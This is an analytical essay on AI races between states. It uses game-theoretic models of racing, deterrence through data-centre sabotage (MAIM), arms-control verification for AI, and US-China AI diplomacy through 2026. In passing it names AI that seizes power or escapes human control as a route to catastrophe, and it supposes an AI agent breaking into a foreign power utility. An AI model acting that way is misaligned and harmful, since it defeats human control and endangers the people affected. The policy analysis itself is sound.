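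Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this situation a trust dilemma and think that model fits the race to superintelligence better than the prisoner's dilemma does. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds a similar pattern among companies. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each company wants to stop if and only if its rivals do. If companies can't reliably see when a rival has stopped, the race becomes a war of attrition, with each holding out in the hope that the others will quit first.

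### When the two states disagree

In the first game, suppose state A puts *p* at 0.5 and state B puts it at 0.05. A races and expects to gain 4.5. B stands aside because it expects to lose 0.5 that way and 1.15 by racing.

Then a new model convinces B almost overnight, much as Mythos changed minds in Washington. B now also puts *p* at 0.5, so it expects to lose 5 if it stands aside but only 2.5 if it races, and it joins the race. A's expected payoff falls from 4.5 to −2.5. Because A's advantage depended on B's disbelief, a government that believes in transformative AI has a reason to keep its forecasts and its best models secret.

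If both states think AI is hard to control, one state's doubts can keep both from racing. Suppose A puts *p* at 0.6 and B puts it at 0.2. B won't race whatever A does, and if A knows this, A won't race either. If B's estimate then rises to 0.6, B might race, and each state will hold back only if it thinks the other is less than 56 percent likely to race. B may be as peaceful as before, but A can no longer rely on B's low estimate, which was its best reason to be sure that B wouldn't race.

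The two states can also disagree about control. Suppose both put *p* at 0.6, but A is confident that it can control powerful AI and B is convinced that nobody can. In the terms Amadori and colleagues use, A holds the dominance doctrine and B the extinction doctrine. A races regardless. B expects to lose 5.2 by racing and 6 by standing aside, so it races too, even though it dreads the outcome. One confident state is enough to start a race, so persuading only one of them of the danger is a poor strategy.

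Published models often leave out such disagreements. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) assumes that two countries have the same information and see the same benefits and risks. Its main result is that countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks. When the perceived risks are higher, countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

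In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race between two states, one of which may be ahead. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. Both states pause if both fear losing control enough, and both race if neither does, especially when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, the outcome may depend on trust, or the leader may pause while the laggard races to overtake it. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is rising, which would make a mutual pause more likely. But their evidence is largely open letters and opinion polls, which don't show that governments share this fear, and President Trump called the danger a hoax four months after the paper was published.

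### What rivals know about each other

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) use a model to show that better intelligence about a rival can make a race more dangerous. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, where *e* measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to all. Every team picks the safety level that is best for it given what the others pick.

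Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by *Δ*. To overtake a leader with safety level *s*, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *Δ*, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The leader is secure only if the first amount is no larger than the second, so it chooses

*s* = *Δ*/*e*,

up to a maximum of 1. A leader far in front can afford complete safety, while one that is barely ahead takes hardly any precautions.

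The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *μ* = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *μ* = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Having no information is safest in every row. Open information is more dangerous than private information in the first row but safer in the last, where enmity is lower and skill matters less than willingness to take risks.

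Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. With two states whose scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first wins with probability

*e*^(*mk*₁) / (*e*^(*mk*₁) + *e*^(*mk*₂)),

where *e* is now the mathematical constant and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. In an even race, a state that gives up a tenth of the safety scale raises its chance of winning to 52 percent if *m* is 1 and to 65 percent if *m* is 6. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners achieves more. Open information is riskier than private information only when the race is highly decisive, and in their worked example the switch comes at *m* = 6. In less decisive races, openness helps because states that discover a wide gap between them compete less.

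Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states that expect rapid AI progress or feel sure of the technical path probably also think the race is decisive. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough to forecast when a bomb would be ready, and by 1944 spending on the Manhattan Project had grown to 0.4 percent of American GDP. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that certainty about whether superintelligence is possible encourages racing. A more precise forecast could therefore make a race more dangerous even if the median date stays the same.

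Other historical cases fit the model. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik publicly in October 1957, when it was close to the United States in the race, and the Americans hurried their own satellite into orbit within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race. Khrushchev boasted about missiles to persuade the Americans to give up, but because he offered no proof of a lead, they built more than 1,000 of their own by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it.

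There is limited laboratory evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind made them more likely to choose the unsafe option. Ministers have advisers and more time to think than the participants did, but they have far more to lose by coming second.

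### Misperception and the race narrative

A real government can't directly observe its rival's payoffs. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in a 1976 book that leaders who arm for defence tend to assume their rivals know this, and so mistake the rivals' response for proof of hostility. In 1978 he explained that this produces a severe security dilemma when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

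Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A large data centre looks much the same whether it is used to train a model for hospitals or for cyberwar, and a model that finds software flaws can help to repair them or to exploit them. Nobody yet knows whether AI will favour attackers overall.

Jervis argued that whether a state should arm or hold back depends on the kind of rival it faces. Arming against a frightened rival provokes it, but restraint encourages an aggressive one to go further. People who disagree about racing to AGI often disagree about which kind of rival their state faces.

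Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, writes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). He argues that the story creates mistrust and may push China into the race it describes.

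The second game shows how that could happen. Suppose that Chinese leaders put *p* at 0.8, so they would race if they thought the chance of the United States racing was above 42 percent. At first they put that chance at 30 percent. After a few years of American speeches about winning the race, they raise it to 50 percent and start racing, even though their beliefs about AI have not changed. Americans who had warned of a Chinese race would then seem to have been right.

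In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, Ó hÉigeartaigh calls it plausible that a leader's advantage in AI could at some point become permanent. But he criticizes the evidence on China, which was thin when he wrote and is still mixed. American rhetoric may matter less than he suggests, because Beijing can also see what American companies spend on data centres. If that spending continued, talking less about a race would do little to reassure anyone.

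### The arguments for and against racing

Advocates of racing usually have the prisoner's dilemma in mind. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing: that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first will gain a decisive strategic advantage, that a country's security depends on who that is, and that some rival is racing or is likely to. Anyone who accepts all four will conclude that restraint only lets somebody else have AGI, rather than preventing it. The commissioners who asked Congress for a Manhattan Project reasoned in much the same way.

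Some people also argue for racing on safety grounds. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by spending extra time on making AI do what its builders intend. He added that once America was clearly going to win, Washington could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for limits on the technology. Other advocates argue that researchers learn to control powerful models by studying them, so a slowdown would delay safety research too.

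Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing would be unwise even if the assumptions were true. They describe several routes to catastrophe: AI that seizes power, people who misuse it, preventive war, a cascade of social breakdowns, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical work on making AI obey its designers addresses only the first. Preventing the others requires laws, treaties and institutions, which take time to build however capable the models become. Racing also leaves less time for the technical work. If it doubles the pace of progress, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models before the next replaces it at the frontier.

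They also doubt that the winner would dominate. A small lead may not give a decisive advantage, and rivals could erase it by stealing the leading model, copying its behaviour or sabotaging its data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum turn these arguments into payoffs. In the advocates' game, each state gets 3 if both hold back, 4 if it races alone, 0 if only its rival races, and 2 if both race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff when both race to 1, because of the dangers, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because the lone racer may not dominate. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. It is no longer strictly dominant, but it is still weakly dominant, because it does as well as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. A state with any doubt about its rival's restraint would therefore still race.

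Their case therefore also depends on the claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. This is plausible, but it isn't captured by a game in which both sides choose once and simultaneously. They also mention that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, their case is stronger than it appears from the payoffs they use. If the payoff when both sides race were −1 instead of 1, restraint would be the better choice even against a rival certain to race.

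Rendall and colleagues warned in October 2026 that the United States might lose the race, that the race might cause a war, and that humanity might lose control of the winner's AI. They think Aschenbrenner's plan needs too much to go right. China would have to fall behind without attacking and then accept American terms, and Washington would have to use its lead to work on safety. An American monopoly on superintelligence might also help a dictator take power in the United States. They add that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be properly aligned. The voluntary White House accord weakens that point a little.

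Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developer may decide the outcome for everyone, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each had an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, the chance that at least one of them would go ahead is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. This is a stronger argument for a slowdown that covers everyone than for one country slowing down alone, because the others could still make the mistake.

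*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains opposing views on faster AI development. Sarah Kreps argues that it could make relations between states more stable by bringing clarity sooner, while Miles Brundage warns that unrestrained competition risks disaster. Kreps's argument is stronger if most of the danger comes from not knowing who is ahead than if it comes from the AI itself.

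### Deterrence and preventive attack

A state that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage, and has fallen too far behind to race, might attack instead. In the game, waiting costs it 10*p*. Suppose that an attack on the rival's AI programme costs *K*, including any retaliation, and stops the programme with probability *w*. Attacking is better than waiting if

*p* > *K*/(10*w*).

| Attack | Cost *K* | Chance of success *w* | Better than waiting if *p* is above |
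|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 0.5 | 30% | 17% |
| Missile strike with limited retaliation | 4 | 50% | 80% |
| Missile strike with a serious risk of nuclear war | 10 | 50% | Never |

These numbers are invented too, but they suggest that sabotage becomes tempting long before open war does. A doubter that suddenly changes its mind is especially likely to end up in this position, because it let years pass when it could have caught up or negotiated. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model of arms programmes by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe, in which the estimated time until a rival finishes predicts preventive war better than the mere existence of its programme. A report that a rival is six months from superintelligence would be more dangerous than a report that the rival is working on it.

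In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed using the threat of sabotage to keep the peace, an idea they called mutually assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) summarises it as a system in which rivals would respond to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance with preventive sabotage. The rivals could start with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. The threat is meant to deter every state from making such a bid.

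Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think MAIM deserves study because it might gain time, but they see several weaknesses in it. Better algorithms and chips would eventually let developers do without huge data centres, leaving fewer targets to attack. As laboratories improve their defences, covert sabotage and cyberattacks may stop working, leaving missiles as the only option. A state might also strike the wrong building, or strike because it mistakenly believes a rival has begun a forbidden training run.

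MAIM also works only if both sides take superintelligence seriously. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction won't expect anyone to bomb a data centre over it, so it may keep building past the point at which its rival feels forced to act. In the game, this is a state with a low *p* facing an armed state with a high one. To deter the doubtful state, the armed state would have to convince it that AI is transformative, which would probably also make it want AI more.

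Outright preventive war faces much stronger obstacles. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. Now both countries have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either one starting a war over activity that looks harmless. They think this could change if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and they also worry that a race would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. Even groundless fears of a first strike could make states quicker to fire in a crisis. James Fearon doubts that superintelligence could defeat the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces. If leaders on both sides agreed, they would have much less reason to attack.

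*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out a framework of the conditions that make a preventive attack more or less likely. Leaders' beliefs about AI are central to this framework. In his newsletter Import AI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sums up the answer to whether the race makes war more likely as "Yes, if people believe in powerful AI". Clark sees a trap for anyone who advises governments, since explaining how powerful AI may become could also make an attack more likely. Rendall and colleagues write that leaders who dismiss superintelligence are less likely to start a war over it, but also less likely to guard against losing control of it.

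Keeping leaders ignorant would be a fragile way to preserve peace, because a single demonstration could end their ignorance and leave them with no plans. Some of MAIM's critics would instead make the outcome depend less on what each side believes. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, advise the United States to prepare to withstand whatever AI-enabled forces its adversaries develop, rather than try to win the race or slow it. In the game, such preparation reduces the loss from standing aside while a rival races. If that loss fell from 10 to 7 in the hard-to-control version, racing would no longer be the better reply to a racing rival, whatever the value of *p*.

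## What differing beliefs mean for AI arms control

States that fear a race can try to limit it by agreement. An agreement doesn't require them to trust each other or share a forecast, but both must believe that a great deal is at stake, that mutual restraint would serve them better than a race, and that they would catch the other side cheating in time to respond.

### What both sides have to believe

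A government that expects AGI in 2045 has little reason to let foreign inspectors into its data centres in 2027. Short timelines make the stakes feel urgent, but that isn't enough to produce an agreement, because a state that thinks AI will be decisive and easy to control may want to win the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that cooperation would bring most of the supposed benefits of racing with much smaller risks. That argument will persuade only a government that doubts it would win or that it could control the AI it built.

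Timelines affect those doubts too. An American lead of four to eight months could well decide a race that ends next year, but it is weak evidence of who would be ahead in 2045. The leader therefore has the least interest in restraint when it thinks the race is nearly over.

Long timelines make cheating easier to catch, because verification takes years to design and negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union began talks on medium-range missiles in November 1981 and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. If the length of tasks AI can complete kept doubling every 3.6 months, the rate METR found in November 2026, it would double 20 times in six years. A government that expects AGI in two years can only sign an agreement that it could check with existing tools, while one that expects AGI in decades has time to develop better tools but sees no urgency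 in funding them.

Detecting cheating is also useless if nobody acts on it. NIPP, an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that the US government is reluctant to call out cheating because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and so keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped (NIPP 2026). A country that responds slowly to cheating on missiles might lose a few years of advantage, but if AI were rapidly improving itself, a delay of even a few months could be too long.

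### Why states refuse inspection

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that a state can remove the other side's fear of cheating by allowing inspections, so that fear alone doesn't seem to explain why arms control is uncommon. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to deter cheating and enough secrecy to keep the inspected state safe.

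Their model has one state that might arm and another that watches it. In each period a secret effort to arm succeeds with probability *λ*. If it hasn't succeeded yet, the other state detects it with probability *τ*. Success is worth *G* to the cheat, compared with being caught and punished, and the effort costs *k*. The deal itself creates a surplus *S*, the costs of arming and conflict that both sides avoid, and the cheat stands to lose it. Leaving out the discount for future payoffs, cheating doesn't pay if

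[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)] × *S* ≥ *λG* − *k*.

With the invented values *S* = 10, *G* = 40 and *k* = 1, the chance of detection has to be at least 22 percent if a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, and at least 63 percent if it has a 20 percent chance. Suppose also that any inspection with more than a 50 percent chance of catching a cheat would reveal so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it had learned than keep the deal. An agreement is then possible in the first case but not the second. Faster AI progress could rule out an agreement in this way even if neither side's intentions changed.

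Coe and Vaynman test the theory on arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what the inspectors saw to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The obstruction made Iraq look guilty and contributed to the 2003 invasion. Between the world wars, the most successful limits covered only the building of large warships, which spies could count without anyone's permission.

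Data centres are a little like those warships. A cluster of 100,000 advanced chips draws more than 100 megawatts, and satellites can photograph its substations and cooling equipment. Two states could probably check a limit on the size of such sites with little cooperation, at least until developers learn to train a model across many smaller ones. A rule about how the chips are used is much harder to check. The same building may hold a hospital's records, a company's training methods and a military customer's work, and an inspector would have to see much of this material to tell a forbidden training run from a permitted one.

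A model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work, are the hardest thing to monitor under an arms control agreement. At one byte per parameter, the 2.8 trillion parameters of China's Kimi K3 would take up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive that no satellite can find. An inspector with enough access to confirm which weights a laboratory holds would also be well placed to steal them, and the inspector's government might gain more from the theft than from the agreement.

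Almost all technologies have both military and civilian uses to some degree. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue that the prospects for arms control depend on how easily outsiders can tell these uses apart and how deeply the technology is integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors need more access when the uses look alike, and access exposes more secrets when the technology is widely integrated. Arms control is hard for AI because its military and civilian uses are difficult to distinguish and it is deeply integrated into both sectors.

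Technical fixes might soften the trade-off. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that AI chips occasionally store a fingerprint of the weights they are training, so that a developer could later show that a training run stayed within agreed limits while revealing as little as possible. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI itself could help monitor agreements. An AI inspector could in principle examine everything, report only "compliant" or "not compliant", and then be erased. But both sides would have to trust the inspector, and it might not exist until after the moment the agreement was meant to govern.

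### Signing early or waiting for a shock

People who want an agreement disagree about when states are most likely to sign one. Some argue for signing early, while neither side knows who would win a race. A state that might lose has a reason to accept limits that protect the loser, and nobody has yet built anything they would have to give up.

The race game from the previous section shows how this works. Suppose that AI is certain to be transformative, winning is worth 10 and losing −10, a race costs each side 4 in added danger, and mutual restraint is worth 2. A state that puts its chance of winning at *w* expects to get

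10*w* − 10(1 − *w*) − 4 = 20*w* − 14

from a race, so it prefers restraint if *w* is below 80 percent. Two states that each see an even contest would both sign. But what matters is what each government believes, and both can be overconfident at once. If each thinks it has an 85 percent chance of winning, neither will sign, although they can't both be right.

The opposing argument is that states agree to arms control only after a shock has brought their beliefs together. Until then, one side thinks the danger is exaggerated, and no forecast will change its mind. Washington's response to Mythos fits this argument, since one working model did more to change minds there than years of predictions. But the shock might be the very catastrophe that arms control is meant to prevent. Even a smaller shock might frighten governments into racing, as Sputnik did.

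The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a test case for both arguments. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks on banning nuclear tests on 31 October 1958, after a conference of experts that summer had worked out how to detect them. The three countries paused testing while they talked, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961 and the United States soon followed. The Cuban missile crisis came in October 1962. In July 1963, negotiators in Moscow finished a treaty in 11 days. The three governments signed it on 5 August, and it took effect on 10 October.

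By then the countries had carried out more than 500 tests between them and had mastered the hydrogen bomb, so the treaty did not come early. The shock argument does more to explain the timing, since the treaty followed the crisis by less than ten months. But the crisis did not settle the argument about inspection. The Americans had wanted at least seven inspections a year to check for underground tests and the Soviets had offered two or three, so the treaty left underground testing out. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains why it banned only tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory.

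Negotiators could finish in 11 days partly because their governments had already been arguing about detection for five years. The lesson for AI may be to work out now how to verify compliance, even if no government will sign an agreement until something frightens it.

Rivals can also come together on arms control without a shock. New Books Network's *Enemies in Agreement* describes a 2026 book in which Jane Vaynman argues that domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible by creating uncertainty. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* finds that states have reached agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones.

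### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting, but the leaders set out no way to check that either country complies. They didn't need to share a view of AGI to agree on human control, because someone who thinks AI is unreliable and overrated has at least as much reason to keep it away from nuclear launch as someone who fears superintelligence.

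President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, a few weeks after the alarm over Mythos. CNAS reports that he and Xi discussed AI and told their officials to set up a channel for more talks. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers Boeing aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (2026) calls the outcome a "mutually useful ambiguity", in which Washington advertised deals and Beijing advertised a doctrine. In a more hopeful commentary, Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai said the summit had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. These accounts suggest that both leaders thought AI was worth discussing, but that the White House did not yet have an AI result it wanted to announce.

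Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed a system of AI incident alerts to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, and the two sides left out chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). China's commerce ministry described the session as the countries' first AI dialogue within their trade consultations (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*), though officials had met separately on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Placing AI under the trade talks gave it a regular slot and senior attention, but it also made people who mostly negotiate tariffs responsible for the subject.

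Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Both governments announced a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits", with the next meeting due by November, and a channel for reporting incidents. Their public statements used different names for the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the two sides would refer to AI as "super intelligence". China's list of outcomes, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), uses "AI" throughout.

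Neither government defined an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is unclear what would be serious enough to report. By mid-November, public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The Chinese list also includes a promise by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) saw no breakthrough but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

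The September deal is reasonable evidence that both governments expect AI to cause incidents that the other might misread, but it does little to show that they agree about anything larger. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

On 10 November Bessent said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release (reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed on "minimum guardrails" and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence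 without defining it. The same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed global AI rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

A day later, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He then described the agreement more narrowly, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A missile-defence battery that fires by itself would violate the first version but perhaps not the second.

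China's account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions neither version. It reports Xi's proposal that the two countries coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but does not record any agreement to do so. No written statement released after the talks contains the military agreement, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how it would work.

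| Meeting | American account | Chinese account | Never written down in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same | Any way to check |
| Beijing, May 2026 | Trade deals; no mention of AI in the fact sheet | A doctrine of "strategic stability" | Terms for the AI talks that the leaders ordered |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" dialogue and incident channel | "AI" dialogue and incident channel | What counts as an incident and what follows an alert |
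| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Minimum guardrails; humans involved in military decisions | Xi's call for coordination and human control | The military agreement itself |

None of these accounts gives a date for any AI ability or commits either country to limit its most advanced models. Xi speaks more readily than Trump about losing control of AI, but China is behind the United States and would gain from an American slowdown. His words would be stronger evidence of fear if China offered to accept a limit that hurt its own laboratories. CNAS wants Washington to put the possible emergence of AGI on the agenda of its AI talks with China and with allies. Trump and Xi could discuss it when they meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

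### Agreements that don't need a shared timeline

States often sign the same treaty for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) separates three aims that governments pursue through arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. It shows that the Nixon administration combined them in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. An American official who expects AGI in 2028 and a Chinese official who expects it in 2050 could likewise support the same AI agreement if it would be beneficial under both forecasts.

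Incident hotlines are useful whatever governments believe about superintelligence. If an AI agent run by an American company broke into a Chinese power utility by mistake, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether this was an attack, and a prompt explanation would help. A hotline costs almost nothing, but it works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

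Human control of nuclear launch is also worth having on any AI timeline, but it may be hardest to maintain when it matters most. Rendall and colleagues point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch, and suggest automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state could also technically keep a promise of human control while giving an officer three minutes to approve a machine's recommendation. Inspectors could hardly check this without seeing a nuclear power's most closely guarded procedures.

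Limits on misuse by terrorists and criminals have a good precedent. In the 1960s Washington and Moscow negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty to keep nuclear weapons from other countries, while they went on building their own. Today neither Washington nor Beijing wants a terrorist group to design a pathogen with a chatbot. The most direct way to prevent this might be to restrict the release of powerful open models, but Chinese officials favour such models and Chinese companies use them to win customers abroad. Bessent has already complained of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, so a discussion of misuse could quickly become one about trade.

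Critics can fairly object that such agreements do not reduce the main danger. A hotline would let governments report a disaster but not prevent it, and no rule about nuclear launch would stop a laboratory from building a system it couldn't control. Cold War history supports this objection. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in June 1963, signed the test ban that August and opened the Non-Proliferation Treaty for signature in 1968, yet the world's stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled between 1963 and its peak in 1986. Leaders can also announce small agreements instead of pursuing a larger one.

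Incident channels and comparisons of testing methods still have some value for a larger agreement later. To run an incident channel, officials have to decide what counts as an incident, and to compare methods of testing models, they have to agree on which abilities are dangerous. An agreement on frontier AI would need both definitions. The channel is better judged by whether officials use it to develop them than by whether it ever carries an emergency call.

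### Proposals from other countries

Other countries have mostly proposed principles. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a declaration on human responsibility for AI weapons, clear chains of command, and testing, but the United States and China did not. Nine months later, Bessent described an understanding between the two countries that covers some of the same issues, which suggests that they objected less to the ideas than to endorsing them in a written declaration with other countries.

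The United Nations has a broader membership, but its new AI bodies deal only with non-military AI. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue among governments, whose first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026. China has proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai, but Trump's rejection of global rules makes American membership unlikely for now.

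Countries without frontier laboratories may have more influence over how an AI agreement is verified than over when it is reached. In 1976, at the suggestion of Sweden, which had no nuclear weapons, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of scientists to study how a worldwide network of seismic stations could detect underground nuclear tests. The group ran international trials of such a network while the great powers were still far from a complete test ban, and its work was ready for the negotiators of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. A group of countries could start similar trials for AI now, using their own data centres to find out how much an inspector can learn about a training run without seeing the weights.
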